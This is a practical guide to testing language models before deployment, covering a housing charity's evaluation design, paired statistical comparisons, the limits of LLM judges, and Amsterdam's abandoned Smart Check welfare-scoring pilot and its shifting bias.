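A duty worker will read each summary and decide whether the charity calls the person back the same day or within a week. The charity writes down this purpose first, because it determines what a good summary contains. The duty worker needs to know where the person will sleep tonight, who is with them, and whether they are ill or in danger. A summary for a funding report would need different facts, and the other model might write it better.

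A summary passes if it includes every essential fact from the request and adds nothing false or unsupported. The charity records omissions and unsupported statements separately, because a complete summary can still be unsafe. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) scored 27 model set-ups on 220 work tasks in a similar way. Of the 2,348 results that met every functional requirement, 113 (4.8%) still failed because of faults such as citations nobody could verify.

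### Drawing the cases

The charity uses closed cases from the past twelve months, which cover both winter and summer. A program picks 300 at random, because staff would tend to pick the cases they remember, which are rarely typical.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The charity needs more prompts because it wants to tell two similar models apart.

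Random sampling produces few cases from small groups. People who need an interpreter make up 3% of the charity's requests and people leaving prison 2%, so the 300 cases would include about nine from the first group and six from the second. The charity therefore draws another 60 at random from each group and reports their results separately. If it averaged all 420 cases together, interpreter users would make up about 16% of the total instead of 3%.

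Sixty cases can reveal a serious failure but cannot separate similar models. For two models tested on the same cases, the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest gap = 2.8 × √(share of cases on which the models differ / number of cases)

If the models differ on 17% of cases, 60 cases are enough to detect a gap of about 15 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. At its stricter 1% significance level, two systems that differ on a quarter of those items would need to be 34 points apart for the difference to be detectable, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

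The charity draws another 40 random cases for developing its prompt and holds back the other 420 until the prompt is final. If staff kept adjusting the prompt after seeing the test results, the prompt would suit those cases, and the score would be higher than it would be on new ones.

### Protecting personal data

The charity wants to know how the models handle personal details, so staff cannot delete them all. They replace names, addresses and phone numbers with realistic substitutes, because blanks such as "[NAME]" would make the requests look different from real ones. They move all the dates in a file by the same number of days, so an eviction that was three days away stays three days away. They leave age, gender and family circumstances unchanged.

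A former neighbour might still recognise someone in the altered files from an unusual story. UK and EU law treats records as personal data if people remain identifiable, so the charity protects these files as carefully as the originals. Only a few staff can open them, and the charity sends them only to suppliers whose contracts forbid training models on them.

### An answer key made of facts

Before any model summarises a request, two caseworkers read it and list the facts a summary must contain. In one invented request, a parent writes that the landlord changed the locks on Monday, that the family can stay with a sister until Friday, and that the insulin has run out.

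| Subject | What the request states | Rule for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Locked out since Monday | Must include |
| Place to sleep | Sister's home until Friday | Must include |
| Household | Parent with two sons | Must include |
| Health | No insulin left | Must include |
| Income, ethnicity, marital status | Nothing | Must not state |

The last row helps graders spot fabricated attributes. For the first 50 requests, the caseworkers list the facts independently, compare their lists and clarify the written rules. They then divide the remaining requests between them.

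The charity could avoid this work by using its past call-back decisions as the correct answers, but those decisions may have been biased. Suppose 100 men and 100 women asked for help, and 50 in each group needed a same-day call. Staff called 45 of those men and 30 of those women, and nobody else. A model that copied the staff exactly would score 100% against their decisions. A model that identified exactly the 100 urgent cases would disagree with the staff on 25 of them and score 87.5%, so the charity would choose the model that repeated its own bias.

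Later outcomes are an imperfect replacement. If a quick call prevented an eviction, the file shows no eviction, and the case may look like it was never urgent. People the charity turned away may have no recorded outcome.

The fact lists avoid most of this problem because staff can check them against the request. If the charity also wants to test judgements of urgency, at least two workers should judge each request using written criteria, with the old decision hidden and names and gender removed where possible. A third worker can settle disagreements. The criteria may still be unfair, for example if they give too little weight to violence at home. IMDA lists no public benchmark for bias in decisions, because each use needs its own definition of fairness and reference answers.

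### Limits set before the results

Before running either model, the charity writes down the results that would rule it out.

| Check | Cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that pass | 300 random cases | At least 70% |
| Summaries that pass in each small group | 60 cases per group | At most 10 points below the random cases |
| Fabricated attributes | 300 random cases | None; one leads to a test on 300 more cases |
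| Swap test: essential facts missing for one gender only | 240 suitable cases | Net gap of at most 3 points |

The charity chose 70% because volunteers had summarised the same requests by hand, and about 70% of a sample of their summaries passed the same test. If it hadn't set the limit in advance, the charity could easily have persuaded itself that 66% was good enough because it had already spent months on the project.

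Graders check for fabricated attributes by comparing each output with its source, as they do for medical answers. The swap test excludes 60 of the 300 requests because they mention a pregnancy or another detail that would make changing the gender misleading, as with the London care records.

### Running the models in the charity's software

Each model receives the charity's final prompt through the software that staff will use. If that software cuts off long emails, for example, a test in an ordinary chat window would give the model facts that it would not receive in actual use.

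The software around the model made a large difference in the customer-service simulations, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same for coding in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. With nine different sets of software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Different teams built the software at different times, so their skill and effort also contributed to the range.

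Liu and colleagues also advise organisations to decide in advance how to count missing results. Suppose model A passes 234 of 300 cases and 12 of its failures are time-outs. Its pass rate is 78.0% if the time-outs count as failures and 81.3% if the charity leaves them out. The charity counts them as failures because the duty worker would have had no summary to read.

Because a model's output varies, the charity also repeats some cases to see how often the result changes.

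### Comparing the models on the same cases

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 200 | 34 |
| Model A fails | 18 | 48 |

Model A passes 234 cases (78.0%) and model B 218 (72.7%), a gap of 16 cases or 5.3 percentage points. The 248 cases on which they had the same result give no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 52. If the models were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

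z = (34 − 18) / √(34 + 18) = 2.2

Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so this result just meets the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.7 to 10.0 points. Model A is probably better, but the gap may be small.

The charity was also a little lucky to get a clear result. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a test must be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. This requires a z of about 2.8, which the charity would need about 470 cases to reach with the same pattern of results. With 300 cases, a true gap of 5.3 points would reach significance only about 60% of the time, so failing to find a gap would not show that the models were equal.

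Using the same cases for both models matters a great deal. Suppose the charity had given 100 cases to model A and a different 100 to model B. One model might have received harder cases, and the test would have to allow for that. The smallest gap it could reliably detect satisfies this equation:

gap = 2.8 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / cases per model)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true pass rates. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of success. If one model passes 65% of cases, the other must pass about 82%:

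2.8 × √((0.65 × 0.35 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 100) = 0.17, or 17 points

Liu and colleagues give the same figure for a test of this size. Few pairs of leading models differ by that much on one task. Even with the charity's 300 cases, treating the two sets of results as unrelated would reduce z from 2.2 to 1.5. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired method typically needed less than half as many items as the unpaired method.

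The swap test uses the same arithmetic. Suppose an essential fact is missing only from the woman's version in 15 of the 240 pairs and only from the man's in 9. The net gap is 2.5 points, which is within the limit the charity set in advance. But the confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 6.5 points, so a larger bias remains possible and the charity should keep checking after it starts using the model.

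### What no fabricated attributes in 300 summaries can show

Suppose graders find no fabricated attributes in model A's 300 summaries. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

A true rate of about 1% is therefore still just compatible with the result at the 95% level. In 20,000 cases a year, that would be 200 people with an invented detail in their summary. Dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked gives roughly this upper limit, provided none contains a fabrication. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or 20 people a year, the charity would need about 3,000 summaries without a fabrication.

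This calculation assumes that graders notice every fabrication. If they miss half, the true rate could be about 2%, or 400 people a year. A good model can also fail a strict limit by chance. A model that fabricates an attribute in 0.1% of summaries has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 300, so the charity's plan allows for a second test.

A charity without a statistician can use free software for these sums. *evalci* (2026) describes one such package, which calculates exact intervals for a pass rate and runs McNemar's test.

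### Grading by people and by language models

Caseworkers grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Two caseworkers grade the same 60 summaries, so the charity can see how often graders disagree.

An LLM judge would be quicker, and many organisations use one. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. LLM judges graded outputs in 14 of the use cases, human reviewers in 13 and fixed rules in 10. Some use cases combined methods.

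A judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss the faults that matter. If 5% of summaries contain a fabrication, a judge that passes every summary will be right 95% of the time and catch no fabrications. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared a judge with a human reviewer on 300 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave the same grade as the reviewer in 77.7% of cases but found only 53.3% of the major errors. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), some LLM checkers found 9% to 20% of the problem items in a grammar benchmark, while one person found 47%.

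Agreement between the judge and human graders also varies with the question. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, on a scale from 0 to 2. On whether answers were based on the source documents, GPT-5.4's average score was 1.67 and the human average was 1.63. On correctness, GPT-5.4's average was clearly higher, at 1.44 against 1.24. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on individual answers and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 for use of the sources and only 0.14 for correctness. The charity should therefore check a judge separately on missing facts and on fabricated attributes.

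If people have graded some of the same outputs, the charity can correct for the judge's mistakes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human graders on legal answers. Out of every 1,000 answers, people accepted 720, and the judge accepted 612 of those (85%). It also accepted 9 of the 280 that people rejected (3.2%). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for the correction:

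true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − wrongly accepted share) / (correctly accepted share − wrongly accepted share)

If this judge passed 70% of another set of answers, the estimated true rate would be (0.70 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032), or about 82%.

The correction is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers. Suppose an LLM judge passes 75% of summaries from both A and B, and accepts 90% of the good ones from each. But B writes more fluently, so the judge accepts 50% of B's bad summaries and only 30% of A's. The share of summaries that are actually good is then 75% for A and 62.5% for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an organisation can reuse one set of human grades for a new model only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Otherwise, people have to grade some of the new model's outputs too.

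*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a constructed example of how an LLM judge's bias can hide a real improvement. A student adds rules for plainer writing to a feedback tool and has an LLM judge score 60 outputs with the rules and 60 without. The judge tends to give longer answers higher scores, and the rules make answers shorter, so the scores show almost no difference (−0.08 points out of 25). The student then grades both versions of 15 randomly chosen items by hand. The judge's scores agree closely with the student's, but a correction based on the hand grades shows that the plainer version is 1.43 points better.

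The opposite error, finding a difference that does not exist, is also common. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, usually considered excellent, produced a false difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. He recommends choosing the items for human grading at random, grading the same items for every model, and collecting at least 30 human grades per model. Anyone adjusting the judge's instructions should use separate cases, such as the charity's 40 development cases.

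He also gives a formula for how much a judge adds once its scores have been corrected:

effective human grades = human grades / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human grades / all cases))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. If people grade 60 of the charity's 300 cases and ρ² is 0.4, which Arawjo recommends as a minimum, the result is about as precise as one based on 88 human grades. Grading all 300 by hand is much better. A judge is more useful for checking thousands of live summaries later.

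A second judge can help people decide which outputs to grade. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two judges, DeepSeek and Claude, each marked 3,000 answers about finance and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers graded all of those, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. Checking some of the agreements matters because both judges can make the same mistake. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the researcher, and Claude more lenient.

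### Test cases generated from a description

A new service may have no past cases. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) offers a way to compare models starting from a description of the task, which can be a single line. One model works out how the cases should vary, writes them and sets the marking criteria. The candidate models answer the cases, and a panel of LLM judges from different companies grades the answers. The software can give less weight to judges that often disagree with the rest of the panel, and to questions that every candidate answers equally well.

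Apartsin and Aperstein generated 25 questions in each of four fields and compared six models. Gemini Flash had the best overall average but came first in only one field.

| Field | Best model | Rank of Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 2 |
| Explaining code | GPT-4o mini | 3 |
| Legal analysis | Gemini Flash | 1 |
| Mathematics word problems | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 |

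The researchers conclude that a general leaderboard would mislead most users. The table supports a milder version of this, since the overall winner ranked in the top three in every field. GPT-4o mini, second overall, would have been a riskier choice because it came fifth of six in mathematics. All six models are now old, and with 25 questions per field, some of the order is uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, GPT-4o mini stayed first in explaining code only 60% of the time.

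The method worked well on science questions with known answers, where its ranking of 13 models correlated at 0.95 with the true ranking. Summaries, which are what the charity needs, are harder to grade. The panel's scores for them correlated at only 0.23 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary. That measure is crude, so the low correlation does not prove that the judges were wrong, but it gives little reason to trust them. The panel can also fail if many judges share a fault. When five judges with the same error joined four good ones, the weighting favoured the five and reversed the ranking.

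Generated cases can also be unrealistic. One of the published examples asks about a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives, a combination that a clinician would probably have questioned. Real requests for help contain spelling mistakes, contradictions and gaps in the facts, and a model may not reproduce these flaws.

CoEval is therefore a reasonable way to reduce ten candidates to three, but a poor basis for the final choice. An organisation without past cases could ask experienced staff to write or correct 50 requests, then collect real ones during a trial in which people still read every original. An organisation that has old files but no labels, as the charity did, can write its own fact lists.

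### Cost, small samples, old cases and privacy

Cost is a serious objection for a small organisation. In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains that those without technical experts or large budgets face "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing.

Most of the charity's own costs are for staff time. At ten minutes each, the fact lists for 420 cases take 70 hours. Grading two summaries per case at four minutes each takes 56 hours, and grading the swapped versions takes another 32. The total is 158 hours, or about a month of one person's work. If the summaries save two minutes per request, they will save about 670 hours a year. The charity can also reuse the fact lists when a supplier replaces its model, so the next test will take about half as long.

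An organisation that lacks the resources for this can run a smaller test, but should expect less conclusive results. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support messages. With 20 test cases, choosing the prompt with the highest score meant choosing an inferior one 43% of the time. With 80 cases, a suitable statistical test could rule out the worst prompt 97% of the time, but it could not identify the best. If a small test finds no clear difference between two acceptable models, the organisation can choose the cheaper one or the one with better data protection.

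Past cases also go out of date. A new housing law or web form can change what people write, so a model that did well on last year's requests may do worse on new ones. The charity can replace a quarter of its cases every six months and keep the rest for comparison. It should also grade a random sample of live summaries each month, since a model's results on past cases may not carry over to live use, as Amsterdam found with its welfare check.

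The privacy objection is harder to answer, because people sent their requests to get help, not to test software. The charity can reduce the risk by using only the files it needs, deleting them on a fixed date, and testing only models it would be willing to use with real requests. Using an LLM judge from another company would share the data with one more recipient. If the records cannot leave the building, the charity can test open-weight models on its own computers or have staff write fictional requests based on the real ones. Not testing also carries a privacy risk, since the chosen model will process 20,000 people's requests a year whether or not anyone has checked what it does with them.

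### When a public benchmark is enough

IMDA advises that a public benchmark can replace a custom test if it is well designed and represents the organisation's own situation. Some public benchmarks come close to meeting these conditions. Zapier, a company that connects office applications, built a benchmark to choose models for its own use because existing ones did not measure whether a model could complete the work. It later released part of the benchmark to the public (Clifton, 2026, *Introducing AutomationBench*). A business that wants a model to update customer records might learn enough from that benchmark to choose one.

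Public results are also enough to draw up a shortlist, or to choose a model when one candidate is far ahead and mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. The charity could choose a model for drafting its newsletter this way, because an editor will read every word before it goes out. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that automated benchmarks are most useful when time, expertise or money is short, and that they cannot meet every purpose.

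A public score would give the charity too little information about the summaries. The duty worker may act on a summary without opening the original request, and if the summary left out the insulin, the worker would have no reason to suspect it.

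## Amsterdam's welfare check: adjusted on past cases, biased in live use

The housing charity's test is a good guide only if next year's requests resemble last year's. Amsterdam made the same assumption with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city tested it on past applications, found that it wrongly flagged too many people with foreign nationalities, and adjusted it until that gap had almost disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. An organisation that tests a language model only on old files runs the same risk, although Smart Check was not itself a language model.

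Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, as described in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city gave the journalists the model and its documentation, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. They therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

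### A score for every application

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and, if it looks suspicious, passes it to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

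The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

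Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution from each piece of information, or feature, and adds them up, so staff can see which features raised a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly. The remaining features could still be clues to these traits, as colleges were on anonymous résumés.

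The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. It acknowledged that these labels were open to interpretation, and they could be biased, like the charity's old call-back decisions.

### Counting the wrongly flagged

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures of fairness for the first version of the model. In the formulas, TP is the number of people the model flagged correctly, FP is the number it flagged wrongly, and TN is the number it correctly did not flag.

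| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | (TP + FP) / whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | FP / whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications who were flagged | FP / (TN + FP) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly.

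The third and fourth measures are closely related:

share of group wrongly flagged = share of sound applications flagged × share of group with sound applications

The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had sound applications. If the city had brought both groups to 13.7% on its chosen measure, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 26% chance of being flagged (0.137 / 0.53), and a non-Dutch one a 34% chance (0.137 / 0.40). The model would have met the city's standard but still been more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

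When the groups' true rates differ, the formula means they cannot be equal on both measures unless nobody is wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model could still narrow both gaps at once.

### Reweighting the past investigations

Before the model went live, the city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

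The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In an invented example, the past files cover 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one. Investigators found problems in 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. A common method gives each file this weight:

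weight = share expected if nationality made no difference / share observed

Half of all 200 files had problems, so a non-Western file with a problem gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83, and one without gets 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. A Western file gets 1.25 with a problem and 0.83 without. After weighting, files with problems make up half of each group, so features that stand in for nationality help the model less. The city adjusted its data in the same directions.

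After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city had not tried to correct other gaps, and reweighting widened one of them. Full-time parents with sound applications had already been more likely to be flagged than non-parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal totals for migrants could also hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

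In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot's results were available, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The pilot with real applicants

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, according to the city's evaluation as reported in Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025). Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide whether a flagged application needed an investigation.

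| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First version, past applications | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted version, past applications | Nearly equal | City did not correct the gap |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

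The sources disagree about how well the model found real errors. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that its flags were about as likely to be right as earlier ones. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. According to Çapkurt, the city also told its council that the model selected cases more effectively than staff.

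Different ways of counting may explain part of this. The model flagged 26% of applications, while caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people. If half the flags were wrong under both methods, caseworkers would wrongly flag 3.5% of people and the model 13%. The share of flags that are wrong can therefore fall slightly while far more people are wrongly flagged. The checklist also stopped some cases before they reached an investigator, so a count taken after that step would be lower. Even so, a 26% flag rate worked against the city's promise of fewer investigations.

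Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. (The MIT Technology Review article describes a parallel human review, which may refer to the checks on flagged cases.)

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project and paid Deloitte, a consulting firm, another €35,000.

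### Why the live results differed

The best-supported explanation is the one for the number of flags. Caseworkers had already picked out suspicious applications to investigate, so more than half of the past investigations in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy". A model trained on this non-random sample of applicants will overestimate the risk in ordinary applications.

Suppose an application has features that are twice as common in problem cases as in sound ones. In training data where half the cases are problems, these features raise the odds of a problem from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%, which is above the 0.56 threshold. If only 7% of real applications are problems, the same features raise the odds from 7:93 to 14:93, a probability of 13%, so the application should not be flagged. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that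 the city could easily have raised it.

A low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, because it produces too many flags in every group. The reweighted model had also looked fair on past data, so something must have differed between that test and the pilot, possibly only by chance.

The pilot's applications were at least a year newer than those in the earlier test, so the applicants may have changed, but neither the city's account nor the journalists' analysis documents such a change. Applicants could refuse to let Smart Check process their data, which might have skewed the sample, but Çapkurt reports that nobody did.

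The method for deciding whether a flag was wrong also changed. Experts had re-examined the earlier applications, whereas staff in the pilot used the checklist, which asked, among other things, whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The two groups could have reached different verdicts on the same file. The earlier test may also have been incomplete, because the experts had checked the applications that the first version flagged. If the city reused those results for the reweighted version, it had no checked outcomes for people whom only that version would have flagged.

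Small numbers are at least as likely an explanation for the gender gap. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men out of 791 each, or 14.2% against 11.6%. The standard error of that gap is:

√((0.142 × 0.858 + 0.116 × 0.884) / 791) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 5.8 points, which includes zero. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap would be clearly significant only if more than about three-quarters of the flags were wrong. The result may reflect a real bias against women, but the gap could easily have arisen by chance in a pilot of this size. The intervals would be wider for smaller groups, such as people with a particular nationality.

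The earlier test results are also somewhat uncertain. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the two sets of results substantively the same.

The evidence therefore supports unrepresentative training data as the cause of the excess flags, but does not explain why the bias reversed. The city has since planned a pilot to learn more about its human screening, announced in Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The pilot adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how common errors are in each group, regardless of whom caseworkers tend to suspect.

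### A failed model or a bad idea

Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project, objects that nobody can ever do that. She thinks the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. She is right statistically, because no finite pilot can show that a gap is exactly zero, though it can show that the gap is probably smaller than a stated limit.

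Some of the people who built Smart Check thought the city had stopped too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had systematically corrected the caseworkers' bias. Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

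The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the plan well before the pilot. Its objections led the city to remove age and reduce the number of variables, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so profiling every applicant was disproportionate. At that rate, the pilot would have included about 47 fraudulent applications, and even if the model had flagged them all, they would have made up only 12% of its flags. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common but a weaker reason for intrusive checks.

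De Zwart advised the city to stop for similar reasons. He thought the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, social security and migration. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

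The pilot cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides are answering different questions. It showed that testing can work in practice, since the city found a serious fault after 1,582 applications and stopped. The new bias may have been partly noise, so the pilot did not show that a fair model is impossible. But even a model with perfectly equal error rates would not have resolved the objection of the Participation Council, whose members opposed profiling poor people at all. Amsterdam consulted them, then went ahead without their agreement. An organisation needs to hear this kind of objection from the people the system will assess before it spends money on a test.

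### Running a live trial as a second test

A test on past cases is cheap and harms nobody, so it should come first and rule out bad models. A live trial can then show what a test on past cases can't, including whether the cases have changed, whether the threshold is wrong for ordinary cases, and how staff react to the output.

The safest start is a shadow trial, in which the model processes new cases but staff work as before and do not see its output. Both methods then handle the same cases, so their results can be compared. Amsterdam lost that comparison when the model replaced the caseworkers. The housing charity could have its model summarise each new request while the duty worker still decides from the original. Staff would use the model's output only after this trial, on a limited number of cases, with a person checking each one.

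| What to monitor | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged, overall and by group | A threshold or training sample that does not suit live cases |
| Inputs compared with those in the past cases | A change in who applies or how they fill in forms |
| Share of each group wrongly flagged, with the counts | Bias, and whether there are enough cases to measure it |
| Errors in a random sample of unflagged cases | Problems the model misses |
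| How often staff overrule the model | Weak flags, or staff who accept whatever it suggests |
| Delays, complaints and corrections | Harm that an error rate does not record |

Some of these give an early warning because they don't depend on the outcome of an investigation. Caseworkers who flag 7% of applications would flag about 14 of the first 200, while a model that flags 26% would flag 52. That difference is far too large to be chance, and the city could have paused to correct the threshold.

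Bias takes much longer to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gender gap in the example above, a trial would need this many people in each group:

2.8² × (0.142 × 0.858 + 0.116 × 0.884) / 0.0253² = about 2,750

That is 5,500 applications, three and a half times as many as the pilot had. At the pilot's pace, de Koning's extra 12 months would have brought the total close to 5,500. The extra time would have made sense statistically, but more people would have faced needless investigations unless the city had gone back to a shadow trial.

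Checking the random sample of unflagged cases also means examining people whom nobody suspects. The pilot left 1,174 applications unflagged. If staff checked 100 of them and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 35 applications. Checking more would narrow the estimate but affect more people, so the organisation should use the least intrusive check that can find an error, such as rereading the documents already on file.

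The organisation should also set the trial's limits in advance, as the charity did for its test on past cases. It could require the whole confidence interval for the gap between two groups to lie within three percentage points of zero by a fixed date. In the example above, Amsterdam's interval reached 5.8 points, so the model would have failed even though the gap might have been due to chance.
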